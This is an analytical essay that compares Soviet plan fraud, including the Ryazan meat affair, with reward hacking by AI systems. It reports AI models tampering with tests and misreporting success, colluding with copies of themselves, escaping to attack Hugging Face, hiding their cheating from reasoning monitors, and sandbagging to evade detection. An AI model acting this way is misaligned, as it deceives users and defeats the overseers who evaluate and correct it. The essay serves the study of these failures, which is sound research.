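Joint ventures, nearly all of them in agriculture, could do more damage than an honestly reported shortfall. In November 1960 officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine recorded the purchase of 2,000 tons of potatoes from local farms, which promised to deliver them in spring. The state paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. By spring there were no potatoes, so the farms had to buy them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles. The farms lost 720,000 rubles that they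 could have spent on growing food. They had met their plan and the buying office had made its planned profit, but workers in eastern Ukraine went hungry.

Harrison uses a simple model to explain why managers lied. They divide their resources between production and deception, and each gets harder the more they do of it. Suppose the plan is 100 units, making *x* units costs *x*²/2, and inventing *f* units costs 4*f*²/2, because lying is riskier. The cheapest way to report 100 is to make 80 and invent 20, which costs 4,000, compared with 5,000 for making all 100. If the plan rises to 120, the manager makes 96 and invents 24, so a harder target increases both real and invented output. If late deliveries double the cost of production, the original plan leads to about 67 real units and 33 invented ones. With the original plan and production costs, heavier penalties, which might raise the 4 to a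 9, cut the invented units to 10.

In this model nobody is completely honest, because inventing the first unit has almost no downside. Many real people feel that even a small lie has a downside, and Harrison cites experiments in which people are comfortable bending the truth slightly but not beyond some point. Soviet emigrants similarly said that minor falsification was normal and large falsification was rare and dangerous.

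The ratchet effect also appears in these files. Managers who were lying anyway could have claimed to beat the plan and collected a larger bonus. In the 16 party cases that give the claimed output as a percentage of the plan, the lowest claim was 100 percent and the median was 100.9. Most of the managers lied just enough to earn the bonus without giving the planners a reason to raise the target.

### Who helped, and how the state responded

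Factories that depended on a supplier would notice at once if its goods didn't arrive. A manager who falsified a report therefore needed the buyer's silence, and often a superior's as well. The average trial had almost three defendants, and the average party investigation found more than five people guilty, with a maximum of 76. Joint ventures involved more than 12 people on average. Buyers made up 12 percent of the accused in the trials and 8 percent in the investigations.

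The difference is much larger for managers' superiors. Party, government and ministry officials made up about 20 percent of the people whom party investigators held responsible, but less than 6 percent of those who stood trial. A Soviet statistical official, interviewed in 1989, said that the "gunfire" aimed at *pripiski* grew weaker as the target became more important.

Even the managers usually got off lightly, except in the courts of 1946–47. These convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months, sent most to prison and sentenced four to death. But by mid-1947 the trials had nearly stopped. In the party investigations, four cases out of five ended in a transfer or something milder, such as a reprimand. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud. Managers were scarce, and many had broken the rules to help their factory or province. Punishing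 them could also have forced the leadership to admit that it had set an impossible plan.

Other evidence supports the idea that steeper rewards lead to more fraud. Harrison cites a 2009 survey in which 6.6 percent of firms that paid senior executives no performance bonus had experienced accounting fraud. The share was 10.5 percent among firms where these bonuses were up to half of executives' pay, and 15.5 percent where they were more than half. This fits Campbell's law, although firms that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways.

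The Soviet samples can't show how common *pripiski* were because they contain only detected cases. Russia listed 121 of the trials but described only about a quarter of them, perhaps the most serious. Nobody knows how the party chose which complaints to investigate, and some files may have gone missing. Harrison infers from the witnesses that small frauds outnumbered the recorded ones by at least a hundred to one, but the calculation uses a ratio of minor to major dishonesty taken from surveys of scientists. The cases are much better evidence of how fraud worked and who took part.

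They also show that fraud came in waves, during the war, around 1952 and around 1960. Stricter enforcement probably doesn't explain these waves. A crackdown usually catches smaller offences than before, but the average fraud grew as the number of frauds rose, and the party commission admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings of the last wave, which ended in the Ryazan scandal over meat deliveries. Harrison found no changes in economic conditions that could explain the timing, and suggests that managers copied one another. The simple model can't account for such copying, because it assumes that each manager decides alone.

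### Models that tamper with their tests

AI models can also change the number without doing the work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints some of the written reasoning that Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) recorded from OpenAI models during training. One model considered making a checking function approve everything. Another noticed that it could read a variable belonging to the test and decided that this would satisfy the test. A Texarkana contractor taught pupils the answers, but these models did something closer to marking their own tests.

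In 2025 METR, the organisation that had found o3 hacking 30 percent of its runs, also tried asking a model to stop. Rogero gives the results:

| What METR added to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

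No request brought the rate below 70 percent. Telling models to follow the rules did reduce cheating in Roth and colleagues' text games, so the effect of a request evidently varies with the model and the task. The Soviet decree of 1946 was backed by the threat of prison, and even that seems to have worked only for a while.

A clear recent example of a corrupted indicator is METR's (2026) attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts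 as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a range of 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

The test had become useless as a measure of ability, although the developer wasn't using METR's score to train the model. Campbell's law doesn't quite predict this. Chicago's census stayed reliable because little depended on it, and by the same logic an outside test should be more reliable than a training reward. But a model that learned in training to look for ways around a test may do the same on any test, including one that earns it no reward.

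METR then looked at other indicators, roughly as Campbell recommended. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. But OpenAI had supplied those scores, and METR had signed a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. An outside evaluator is most useful when the organisation it evaluates controls neither the evaluator's data nor its publications.

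Rogero collects other cases from 2026. The coding company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard programming benchmark, and judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions had come from retrieving a known answer. Such retrieval corrupts the benchmark as coaching corrupted the Texarkana test. The research group Transluce studied real coding sessions with users and found high rates of models lying about whether a task had succeeded and weakening the processes for checking the work. Almost 2 percent of the sessions contained severe cases. Telling a user that unfinished software works is the closest AI equivalent of *pripiski*, and the user is in the position of the families who moved into the Chelyabinsk flats.

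There are also signs of collusion. OpenAI described to METR attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to Rogero, OpenAI models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It patched the flaws and resumed training, but within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. Several participants worked together, as in the Ovruch potato fraud. But a Soviet manager had to win over a buyer with separate interests, while the models cooperated with copies of themselves or with other OpenAI models.

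### Penalising what the monitor can see

Models often write down their plans to cheat, so a developer can have another model monitor their reasoning and flag such plans. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that lowering the reward whenever the monitor flags a plan to cheat can teach models to hide their intentions and continue cheating.

The reason is that the penalty applies to what the model writes. Suppose a model honestly passes a hard test 30 percent of the time and gets a reward of 1 for passing. The developer subtracts 1 whenever the monitor detects a plan to cheat.

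| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Cheating with the plan written down | 0 |
| Cheating without a visible plan | 1 |

Training will move the model away from open cheating, but hidden cheating gets the most reward. Honesty gets more reward only if the monitor also catches more than 70 percent of hidden cheating, or if the task becomes easier. Once the model stops writing down its plans, the developer loses the evidence that would reveal the problem.

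The Soviet crackdown may have had a similar effect. By June 1947 the Russian justice minister was reporting that new cases had become insignificant and that none involved offences committed after the decree. But the party later found larger and more elaborate frauds, which suggests that managers had not become honest. The wartime cases were mostly co-insurance, while in the late 1950s the main type became joint ventures, in which the buyer was a full partner. A false receipt for potatoes is harder to expose than a missing tank. Harrison doesn't claim that the trials caused the change, and other things changed in the more than ten years between the trials and the last wave of frauds.

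OpenAI avoids training its models against their written reasoning, which METR considers good practice. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was so easy to see. METR argued that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also have detected something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

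GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appeared to misbehave less than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI ran it in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These tests measured what Astra could do under instruction and don't show that it was hiding anything in the coding tasks, but they make the fall in flags harder to interpret.

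Evidence from a model's actions is more useful here than evidence from its reasoning. OpenAI built a test, informed by the attack on Hugging Face, that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the target they're allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. A model can't pass merely by keeping quiet about its plans, but it could pass by recognising that it's being tested. OpenAI accepts that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

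### Whether abler agents spoil their own evaluation

Wang and Huang divide reward hacking into two regimes. In the *Goodhart regime*, the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts effort towards whatever it measures. In the *Campbell regime*, the agent also spends effort on weakening the evaluation, by producing work that is harder to judge. They conjecture that agents move from the first regime to the second once they pass some capability threshold. A weak agent needs all its effort to do the task, but a stronger one gets less and less from each extra unit of effort on it, until it would gain more by weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture that the designers could then be worse off with a more capable agent.

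For example, suppose an evaluator scores an agent on the average of two qualities, and the designers also want that average to be high. Each quality is the square root of the effort the agent puts into it. The agent tries only to maximize its score. It can use 20 units of effort to make the second quality impossible to judge, and the evaluator then bases the whole score on the first.

| Effort available | Score if it leaves the evaluation alone | Score if it spoils the evaluation | What the designers get |
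|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

Below a threshold of 40 units, the agent splits its effort evenly, and a more capable agent is better for everyone. Above it, the agent spends the 20 units and puts the rest into the first quality. The designers then get less from an agent with 50 units than from one with 30, and no more from an agent with 100 units than from one with 40.

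The result depends on how the evaluator treats what it can't judge. Here it ignores the missing quality and counts the other one double. If it gave no credit for the missing quality, an agent with 100 units that spoiled the evaluation would score 4.5 instead of 7.1, and spoiling would never benefit an agent, however capable. Nor would spoiling benefit an agent under Wang and Huang's own formula for how it weighs each quality, because a quality that drops out of the evaluation stops earning reward. Their conjecture needs the added assumption that degrading the evaluation brings a gain that grows with capability. An evaluator who refuses credit for anything unverifiable might remove that gain, but would also reject some good work.

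Wang and Huang say they haven't proved either conjecture. They argue that at some point the agent must gain more than it loses by spoiling the evaluation, but they haven't shown in general that this stays true afterwards. The second conjecture holds only if the first is true and the change is sharp. They also assume that an evaluation never covers more as the agent becomes more capable, because complicated work is harder to check. This assumption could fail if developers use equally capable models as evaluators.

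Their Campbell regime is also narrower than Campbell's law. It excludes stealing the answers and changing the evaluator's code, for example to make a checking function approve everything. It does include hiding a mistake in a program too long to review.

Whether more capable models cheat more is unclear so far. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally do, although each found an exception among one company's models, and a third in which they cheat less. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but stayed within its limits on the test where Sol often didn't. Task difficulty has a more consistent effect. Kunvar Thaman found with a benchmark that models that behave well on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions, and Roth and colleagues found the same. Harrison's model predicts this, because in it the manager lies more when the plan becomes harder to meet honestly. Capability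 seems to matter more for what kind of cheating is possible, since a weak model couldn't have broken into Hugging Face.

Wang and Huang suggest that a confirmed shift between regimes would be the first documented case of an agent degrading its own contract, something "never cleanly observed in human organizations". Harrison's files contradict most of this. The farms of Ovruch gave up 720,000 rubles to maintain a false record. In 1958 officials in the Krasnyi Kholm district had farm managers pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products from shops in Moscow and Leningrad, so that the farms could sell them to the state as their own. Both groups used resources to make the state's figures less informative when they could have used them for production, and that choice defines the Campbell regime. The police officers Campbell described, who delayed recording complaints, are another example.

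The files don't show a threshold of capability. Managers turned to more elaborate schemes over the years, and may have become better at deception with practice. But Khrushchev's targets for meat and housing were also rising, managers were copying each other, and the archives contain no measure of a manager's ability. An experiment with AI models could separate these causes by giving weaker and stronger models the same task and the same chance to obscure their work.

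Such an experiment would still leave out the most important feature of the Soviet cases, which is that the evaluator had a stake in the result. Wang and Huang have one agent facing an evaluator with no interests of its own. Tank factory no. 255 got away with its false reports for as long as it did because the provincial party secretary, who should have exposed them, also needed the factory to succeed.

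## The AI as the whole bureaucracy

Like most Soviet officials above the factory floor, the party secretary who covered for the tank factory answered to his superiors for what the people below him produced. So did ministers, who were agents of the leadership and principals of the factories. According to *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries*, a few ministers, such as Sergo Ordzhonikidze and later Kaganovich, also belonged to the leadership, so they could defend their industries among the people who were supposed to judge them.

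Suppose a ministry has ten factories, each with a target of 100 machines. Nine of them meet it, and the tenth makes 60 but reports 100. The ministry's reported total is 1,000, as planned. The minister is better off accepting the tenth factory's report, because exposing it would lower the total to 960 and the ministry would miss its own plan.

### What happens to an error on the way up

When reports are added together, honest mistakes partly cancel. Suppose 25 districts of equal size each misjudge their harvest by about 10 percent, some too high and some too low, independently of one another. The regional total is typically wrong by only about 2 percent (10 divided by the square root of 25). Lies told to meet a target don't cancel, because they all raise the total. If every district adds 10 percent, the total is 10 percent too high, and if the region adds another 10 percent before sending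 it on, Moscow receives a figure that is 21 percent too high.

A total can also be wrong when every report in it describes something real. The farms of Krasnyi Kholm, for example, bought butter in shops and sold it to the state, so the state counted the same butter twice. An inspector who checked one of those farms would have found that it did deliver butter. To discover the mistake, somebody has to compare the two sales, but the records needed for this stay at the bottom of the hierarchy while the total is passed up.

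### The Ryazan affair

In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. According to Harrison, national deliveries would have had to rise from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Khrushchev chose Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, to lead the campaign. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what followed. Ryazan had reportedly tripled its milk yields in five years, so Khrushchev thought it could do the same with meat. But officials there had been falsifying the milk figures since about 1954.

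On 30 December 1958 the regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons of meat for the coming year, about 50 percent more than the state plan of 51,000. Aleksei Larionov, who ran the region as its first party secretary, told Khrushchev by telephone. Within days one of Khrushchev's officials arrived and asked, supposedly on his behalf, for 150,000 tons. Larionov agreed, and *Pravda* printed the pledge on its front page.

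Larionov then put the same pressure on the districts. In October 1959, when the region plainly didn't have enough cattle, he gathered the district party secretaries, got two loyal ones to promise to fulfil the plan, and called on the rest by name. One of them recalled that nobody asked how they would do it. A "meat commission" telephoned the districts at night and sometimes demanded hundreds of tons by morning. It took animals from farms and private citizens. Colleagues warned Larionov that handing over young and underweight cattle would destroy the region's reserves, but he replied that they had given their word. The campaign ended with hundreds of thousands of cattle slaughtered.

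On 16 December Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. Investigators later concluded that the true figure was about 60,000, and their estimates account for nearly all of the remaining 90,000 or so.

| Source of the reported meat | Tons | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Real deliveries from Ryazan | about 60,000 | Farms handed over their own animals |
| Purchases | 39,500 | Agents bought meat and cattle, often in neighbouring regions and even in Moscow shops, and submitted them as Ryazan's |
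| "Reassigned" cattle | 31,200 | Farms counted thin cattle at once but kept them to fatten; they counted some twice and invented others |
| Paper transactions | at least 16,800 | Cooperatives sold meat back to farms, which submitted it again as new |

The paper transactions exploited a rule that let a region distribute half of its above-plan meat to local people through consumer cooperatives. Most of this meat went back to the farms, at least on paper, and there was no limit to how many times it could circulate this way. The purchases were legal, and Moscow had even authorised the 31,200 tons of reassigned cattle, well above the original limit of 10,000. The chairman of the meat commission said that the head of the Russian republic's government had cleared the figure with Khrushchev.

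Several people tried to stop the fraud. In the spring of 1959 inspectors from the agriculture ministry found deception on 11 state farms. Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow, and the investigation ended. That October the region reported 26,300 tons in ten days, and the republic's statistical office sent two officials to find out how. Larionov demanded that the office recall them, and it did. In 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a local buying office, wrote to Khrushchev that the farms had met their plan and the shops had made their profits, and asked, "Where is the meat?" The district secretary called a meeting to denounce him as a drunkard and collected more than 60 signatures against his claims. About 60 people also signed a letter answering a warning about another district. Averkii Aristov, who supervised the Russian regions from Moscow, later asked how the leadership could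 have failed to believe so many comrades. But the signers included that district's own party secretaries and farm chairmen, who were hardly independent witnesses.

By then Larionov had promised 200,000 tons for 1960. Harrison cites figures showing that by October of that year the region's collective farms owed 350 million rubles and had 2.6 million in the bank. On many farms peasants had stopped coming to work because nobody could pay them. Larionov killed himself on 22 September 1960, the day before the party was due to dismiss him. Nobody in Ryazan faced criminal charges. The leadership told party secretaries across the country that Ryazan had fulfilled two annual plans, although one of its members had admitted at a closed meeting a week earlier that the region had fulfilled only one.

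Almost everyone involved was both a principal and an agent.

| Actor | Answered to | Gave orders to | Gain from a good report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev | Colleagues who could depose him, and did in 1964 | Regional leaders | Evidence that his meat policy worked |
| Aristov | Khrushchev | Larionov | Confirmation that he had been right to trust Larionov |
| Larionov | Aristov and Khrushchev | District secretaries | Honours and influence in Moscow |
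| District secretaries | Larionov | Farms, shops and buying offices | Promotion and protection |
| Farm chairmen | District secretaries | Farm workers | Relief from the pressure to deliver |

This makes it hard to say which of them corresponds to a misaligned AI. Larionov gamed a measure, as the manager does. But he also imposed it on the districts, as the planner does, and he had accepted the target from a leader who wanted to hear it. He also differed from the managers in Harrison's files, who usually claimed to have beaten the plan by a percent or less so that it wouldn't rise. Larionov claimed three times the plan and then volunteered for four, which guaranteed trouble the following year.

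Gorlizki argues that fraud on Ryazan's scale also depended on trust between officials, because other regions faced the same pressure from above and the same enthusiasm. In Kirov, another farming region in the same campaign, the first secretary bullied his officials even more, yet the region counted only 3,100 tons of reassigned cattle in 1959 and less than 1,000 tons of paper transactions, out of about 97,000 tons delivered. Ryazan's fraud needed farms, shops, accountants and buying offices to lie for one another. Of 18 district secretaries close to Larionov in 1956, 15 were still in their posts four years later, and several had falsified milk figures together. Kirov's leader had replaced 40 first secretaries in 1954 and 1955 alone, in a region with 42 districts, and few officials would take risks for him or for each other.

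Two regions aren't enough to prove the point, and Kirov's officials weren't honest either, since they had bought 37,000 of the region's 97,000 tons. But the comparison supports treating the group as the unit, because the targets and rules were much the same in both places. It also implies that the loyalty and experience that make a team good at its work may make it good at deceiving its superiors.

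Ryazan could buy meat from its neighbours, but Harrison points out that the regions couldn't all do so at the same time. As other regions copied Ryazan's pledges, they competed for the same animals.

### The prices that stayed "unchanged"

Ryazan collapsed within two years, but another distortion lasted more than twenty years because it suited people at every level and required very little lying. Harrison (1998), in *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, studies how planners added up industrial output between 1928 and 1950. If output had been valued at current prices, a factory could have met a target in rubles by charging more, so planners valued everything at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27".

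This worked for products that had existed in 1926/27. At first, the enterprise invented the price for anything newer, usually from the cost of the first small batches. Suppose a new lathe costs 1,000 rubles to make at first and 500 once the factory is making thousands. The plan price stays at 1,000, so the factory gets twice as much credit per ruble spent as it did at the start. General inflation added to the effect, because newer products entered the list at the costs of the year they were introduced. A 1934 document put the "unchanged" prices of new metal products at four to five times the price of imports, or more.

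Officials knew about this and reformed the system in 1935. An enterprise with a new product now had to set its plan price by finding a similar older product and reducing the new product's current price in proportion to the older one's price rise since 1926/27. But the enterprise could choose the older product. Suppose a new lathe costs 1,200 rubles. If the factory compares it with a lathe that cost 100 rubles in 1926/27 and costs 300 now, the plan price is 400. If it chooses a lathe introduced in 1934, whose official "1926/27" price is really a 1934 price that has hardly changed since, the plan price is close to 1,200. The factory can nearly triple its recorded output by picking a different comparison, without making a false entry in its accounts.

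Officials could have cut the inflated prices already on the list. They mostly didn't, because they had adopted a rule that no revision should normally change a ministry's total output by more than 1 percent. A larger change would have meant revising published growth figures and plans already issued, the two reasons an internal Gosplan review gave for leaving the general price level alone. The commission in charge also had too few staff to check tens of thousands of prices.

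Factories gained from the inflated values because their rewards depended on meeting the plan, and ministries gained because the same totals measured their success. The leadership could announce that industrial output had grown more than elevenfold between 1928 and 1950. Harrison treats ministries and factories as one agent facing the planners. He admits this is a simplification, but their interests mostly coincided on this question.

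The planners also had a defensible reason to keep the system. It stopped factories from raising the prices of existing products, and Harrison finds that those prices held steady through the 1935 reform. A factory that wanted to inflate its figures had to introduce a new product, or at least appear to, which took effort. The drawback was that the "unchanged" ruble came to mean different things in different industries. By 1947, goods worth 25 rubles at current prices could count as one "unchanged" ruble in parts of the food and consumer industries, while in shipbuilding one current ruble counted as one "unchanged" ruble.

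The head of Gosplan, Nikolai Voznesenskii, switched planning to current wholesale prices in 1949. He lost his job that March and was later executed, though nobody has established a connection to the price reform. From 1953 the planners again used fixed prices, this time those of 1952.

### Teams of AI agents

Developers now build systems in which one AI agent divides a task among several others and combines their answers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the economics of delegation applies directly to these systems. The supervising agent is the principal. It can't see everything the others have read, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and it usually receives their conclusions without their reasoning. If one of the other agents has aims of its own, it can exploit what the supervisor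 doesn't know.

Economists call the use of hidden actions *moral hazard*, as when an employee shirks because nobody is watching, and the use of hidden characteristics *adverse selection*, as when a seller conceals that a car is defective. Rauba and colleagues apply these terms to AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the principal doesn't share. A model that secretly works against its instructions now is a case of moral hazard, while one that behaves well to win trust and use it later is a case of adverse selection.

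Rauba and colleagues argue that a supervising AI would gain little by delegating work if it then examined all of it, and that some of a model's computation isn't in readable form anyway. This is a convincing answer to the objection that a supervisor could read everything, although the supervisor could still check a random sample. Their claim about conflicting goals is weaker, because the evidence they cite comes largely from experiments in which researchers set up a conflict, for example by telling a model that its operators were about to replace it.

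False reports don't seem to need a conflict like that. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models ordinary office tasks that they couldn't complete properly. In some tasks the tool for reading a file was broken, and in others the user asked for a document that didn't exist. An agent counted as deceptive if its final report made the task look more successful than the record of its actions did. When the reading tool failed, Kimi K2 gave an answer without disclosing the failure in 97.5 percent of cases. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate on this task, at 27.5 percent. Some agents wrote a file and presented it as the one they had downloaded.

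Nobody had asked these agents to lie or threatened them, and asking them not to invent results helped only a little. Deception was more common when the user required a strict answer format, such as multiple choice. A Soviet output form had a similar weakness, since it had a space for tons produced but might have had none for explaining why nothing was produced. Guo and colleagues tested single agents reporting to a user, so their results don't show what a chain of agents would do. But a supervising agent that reads only final reports has no more information than that user had.

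In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to AI teams and individual agents to find out whether a team behaves worse than its members. In each task, business success conflicted with ethics. In ten tasks, based on real cases in which American regulators had penalised companies, an AI consultancy wrote proposals for clients. For example, a regional bank wanted higher profits, and discriminatory lending was one way to get them. In the other two, an AI software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

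With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, teams scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also scored the teams lower, 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

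Transcripts suggest two reasons. The first is that a manager agent split each task into parts. An agent working out financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was legal or fair, because that wasn't part of its job, whereas a single agent working on the whole problem always discussed the ethics. The second reason, which Evtiukhin would have recognised, is that agents ignored objections or didn't raise them. In the consultancy, some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal didn't mention the concerns. In the software team, one agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced system itself, but it approved the strategy without comment.

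These teams produced bad outcomes without Ryazan's years of loyalty or a bonus. Shen and colleagues had given the agents a common goal, so the result is evidence against the principal-agent account as a complete explanation, since that account traces bad outcomes to conflicting interests. The result supports comparing a misaligned AI system to the whole bureaucracy, where dividing up the work can itself cause the harm.

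### Whether a supervisor catches mistakes

A hierarchy ought to be able to check its members' work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a simple case in which *n* agents each do one part of a job, each makes an error with probability *p*, and the whole job fails if a single error survives. If nobody checks, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a supervisor catches each error with probability *d*, the probability is

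1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With ten agents that each have a 5 percent error rate, an unchecked job fails 40 percent of the time. A supervisor who catches three errors in four reduces that to 12 percent. Adding more agents makes failure more likely, because one correct subroutine doesn't repair a broken one. Honest errors in the 25 harvest reports, by contrast, mostly cancelled out, because a surplus in one district makes up for a shortfall in another.

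The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the supervisor always catches the same share of them. In Ryazan the errors were coordinated and the supervisors wanted the false figure, so *d* was close to zero for the errors that mattered most. The approving agent in Shen and colleagues' software team also caught no errors, although it had no such motive.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of team designs so far, found that teams of AI agents did better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same overall computing budget for single agents and teams. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent, because its members could look into different sources at once. On a planning task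 in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and agents working separately did 70 percent worse. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. A team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, and used much of its computing budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams without a coordinator and 4.4 times in teams with one. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the probability of failure, though *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites them alongside its formula for that probability. Teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. So central checking seems to help, but by much less than the larger numbers suggest.

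### The developer as the ministry

A single AI model belongs to a different hierarchy. The developer trains the model and decides which version to release, so the developer is the model's principal. The developer is also an agent of its customers and investors, who judge it partly by test scores. An outside evaluator produces some of those scores. In this hierarchy, the developer corresponds to the ministry, the model to the factory and the evaluator to the statistical office.

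In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied such an arrangement at Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that developers like to advertise. Singh and colleagues found that the site had let a handful of companies test several private versions of a model before release and publish only the score they preferred. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4.

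Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck in which questions people ask and how they vote. With 27 equally good versions, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the true level on average. If the standard error is 10 rating points, the developer gains about 20 points by testing all 27 versions and reporting only the highest score.

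That advantage should shrink if the released version keeps collecting new votes. Another may last, because the developer can release one of the 27 versions that better suit voters' tastes. If voters prefer long or flattering answers, the ranking will reward a model for giving them, even where they are less accurate. This can happen without the model gaming the ranking.

An auditor examining any one of the 27 versions would find real answers and real votes, just as an inspector in Ryazan would have found real meat from the Moscow shops. The distortion comes from the developer's choice of which results to report. Requiring developers to publish every score would remove it, but giving the model a better reward function would not.

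The evaluator's interests also matter. A ranking that leaves out the best-known models attracts fewer visitors, which presumably gives its operator a reason to accommodate the companies that make them. An evaluator may also be reluctant to correct a faulty method once companies have advertised their scores, because a correction means revising published results. Soviet planners kept using the faulty "unchanged" prices for two decades partly to avoid such revisions.

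### Whether a bureaucracy can be misaligned

A misaligned AI system is normally one that pursues the wrong goal, but it isn't obvious that a bureaucracy pursues any goal. Nove makes this objection to the idea of a single actor, and *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries* describes conflicting interests and priorities at every step between an order and its execution. In Ryazan, Khrushchev wanted meat for the cities and a victory over the United States, Larionov wanted to keep his promise to Khrushchev, and the farms presumably wanted to keep their cattle. One could say afterwards that the region as a whole was maximising reported tons, but one could have named another goal just as easily if the herds had survived, so attributing a goal to the region doesn't explain what happened.

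The usual reply, that harmful results don't require anyone to intend them, is true. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, for example, nobody in the main experiment had told the agents to ignore ethics. But this shows only that a group can do harm without a harmful goal. To show that the group is the right thing to study, a researcher would have to keep its members the same, change how they work together, and get a different result.

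Shen and colleagues compared one model alone with a team made from copies of it. Other results in the same paper suggest that a team's ethics depend on its members. The researchers generated 90 consultancies, with between 3 and 16 agents and various chains of command, and the choice of structure made little difference. Proposals did become less ethical as the share of agents told to ignore ethics rose. The choice of model mattered too. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and with OpenAI's models a gap between the single model and the team appeared in only some scenarios.

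The clearest evidence comes from replacing Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5. Better members wouldn't help much if the organisation were the whole problem, but they should close the gap everywhere if the members were.

| Task | Ethics gap between team and single agent, Opus 4.1 | The same gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

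These gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. The newer model almost closed the gap in the first two settings. On news recommendation, it behaved better alone and in a team by the same amount, so the team was still as far behind as before. A developer who had tested Opus 4.5 only on its own would have judged team behaviour fairly accurately in two settings and too favourably in the third, and could not have told from the single-agent results which setting was the exception.

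## How a trained model differs from a manager paid a bonus

Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 because Anthropic had trained it differently. A Soviet ministry had no equivalent way to improve a factory director. It could replace one, but only with another adult whose character had already formed. It could also offer a bonus, but a bonus gives a person a reason to act on wants they already have, whereas a training reward changes the wants themselves, or whatever a model has in their place.

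### What a reward changes

Suppose a director can earn a 400-ruble bonus by reporting steel that doesn't exist. The director would pay 150 rubles to avoid the risk of punishment and another 300 to avoid a guilty conscience, so lying isn't worthwhile. If the ministry raises the bonus to 600 rubles, the director lies. The director's conscience is as strong as before, but the bonus now outweighs the guilt and the risk of punishment combined. If the ministry abolishes the bonus, the lying stops.

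Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that scored well more likely, without offering the model a bonus. For example, if a coding model cheats on one attempt in ten and cheating scores better than honest work, each round of training might double the odds of cheating.

| Rounds of training | Attempts on which the model cheats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 99% |

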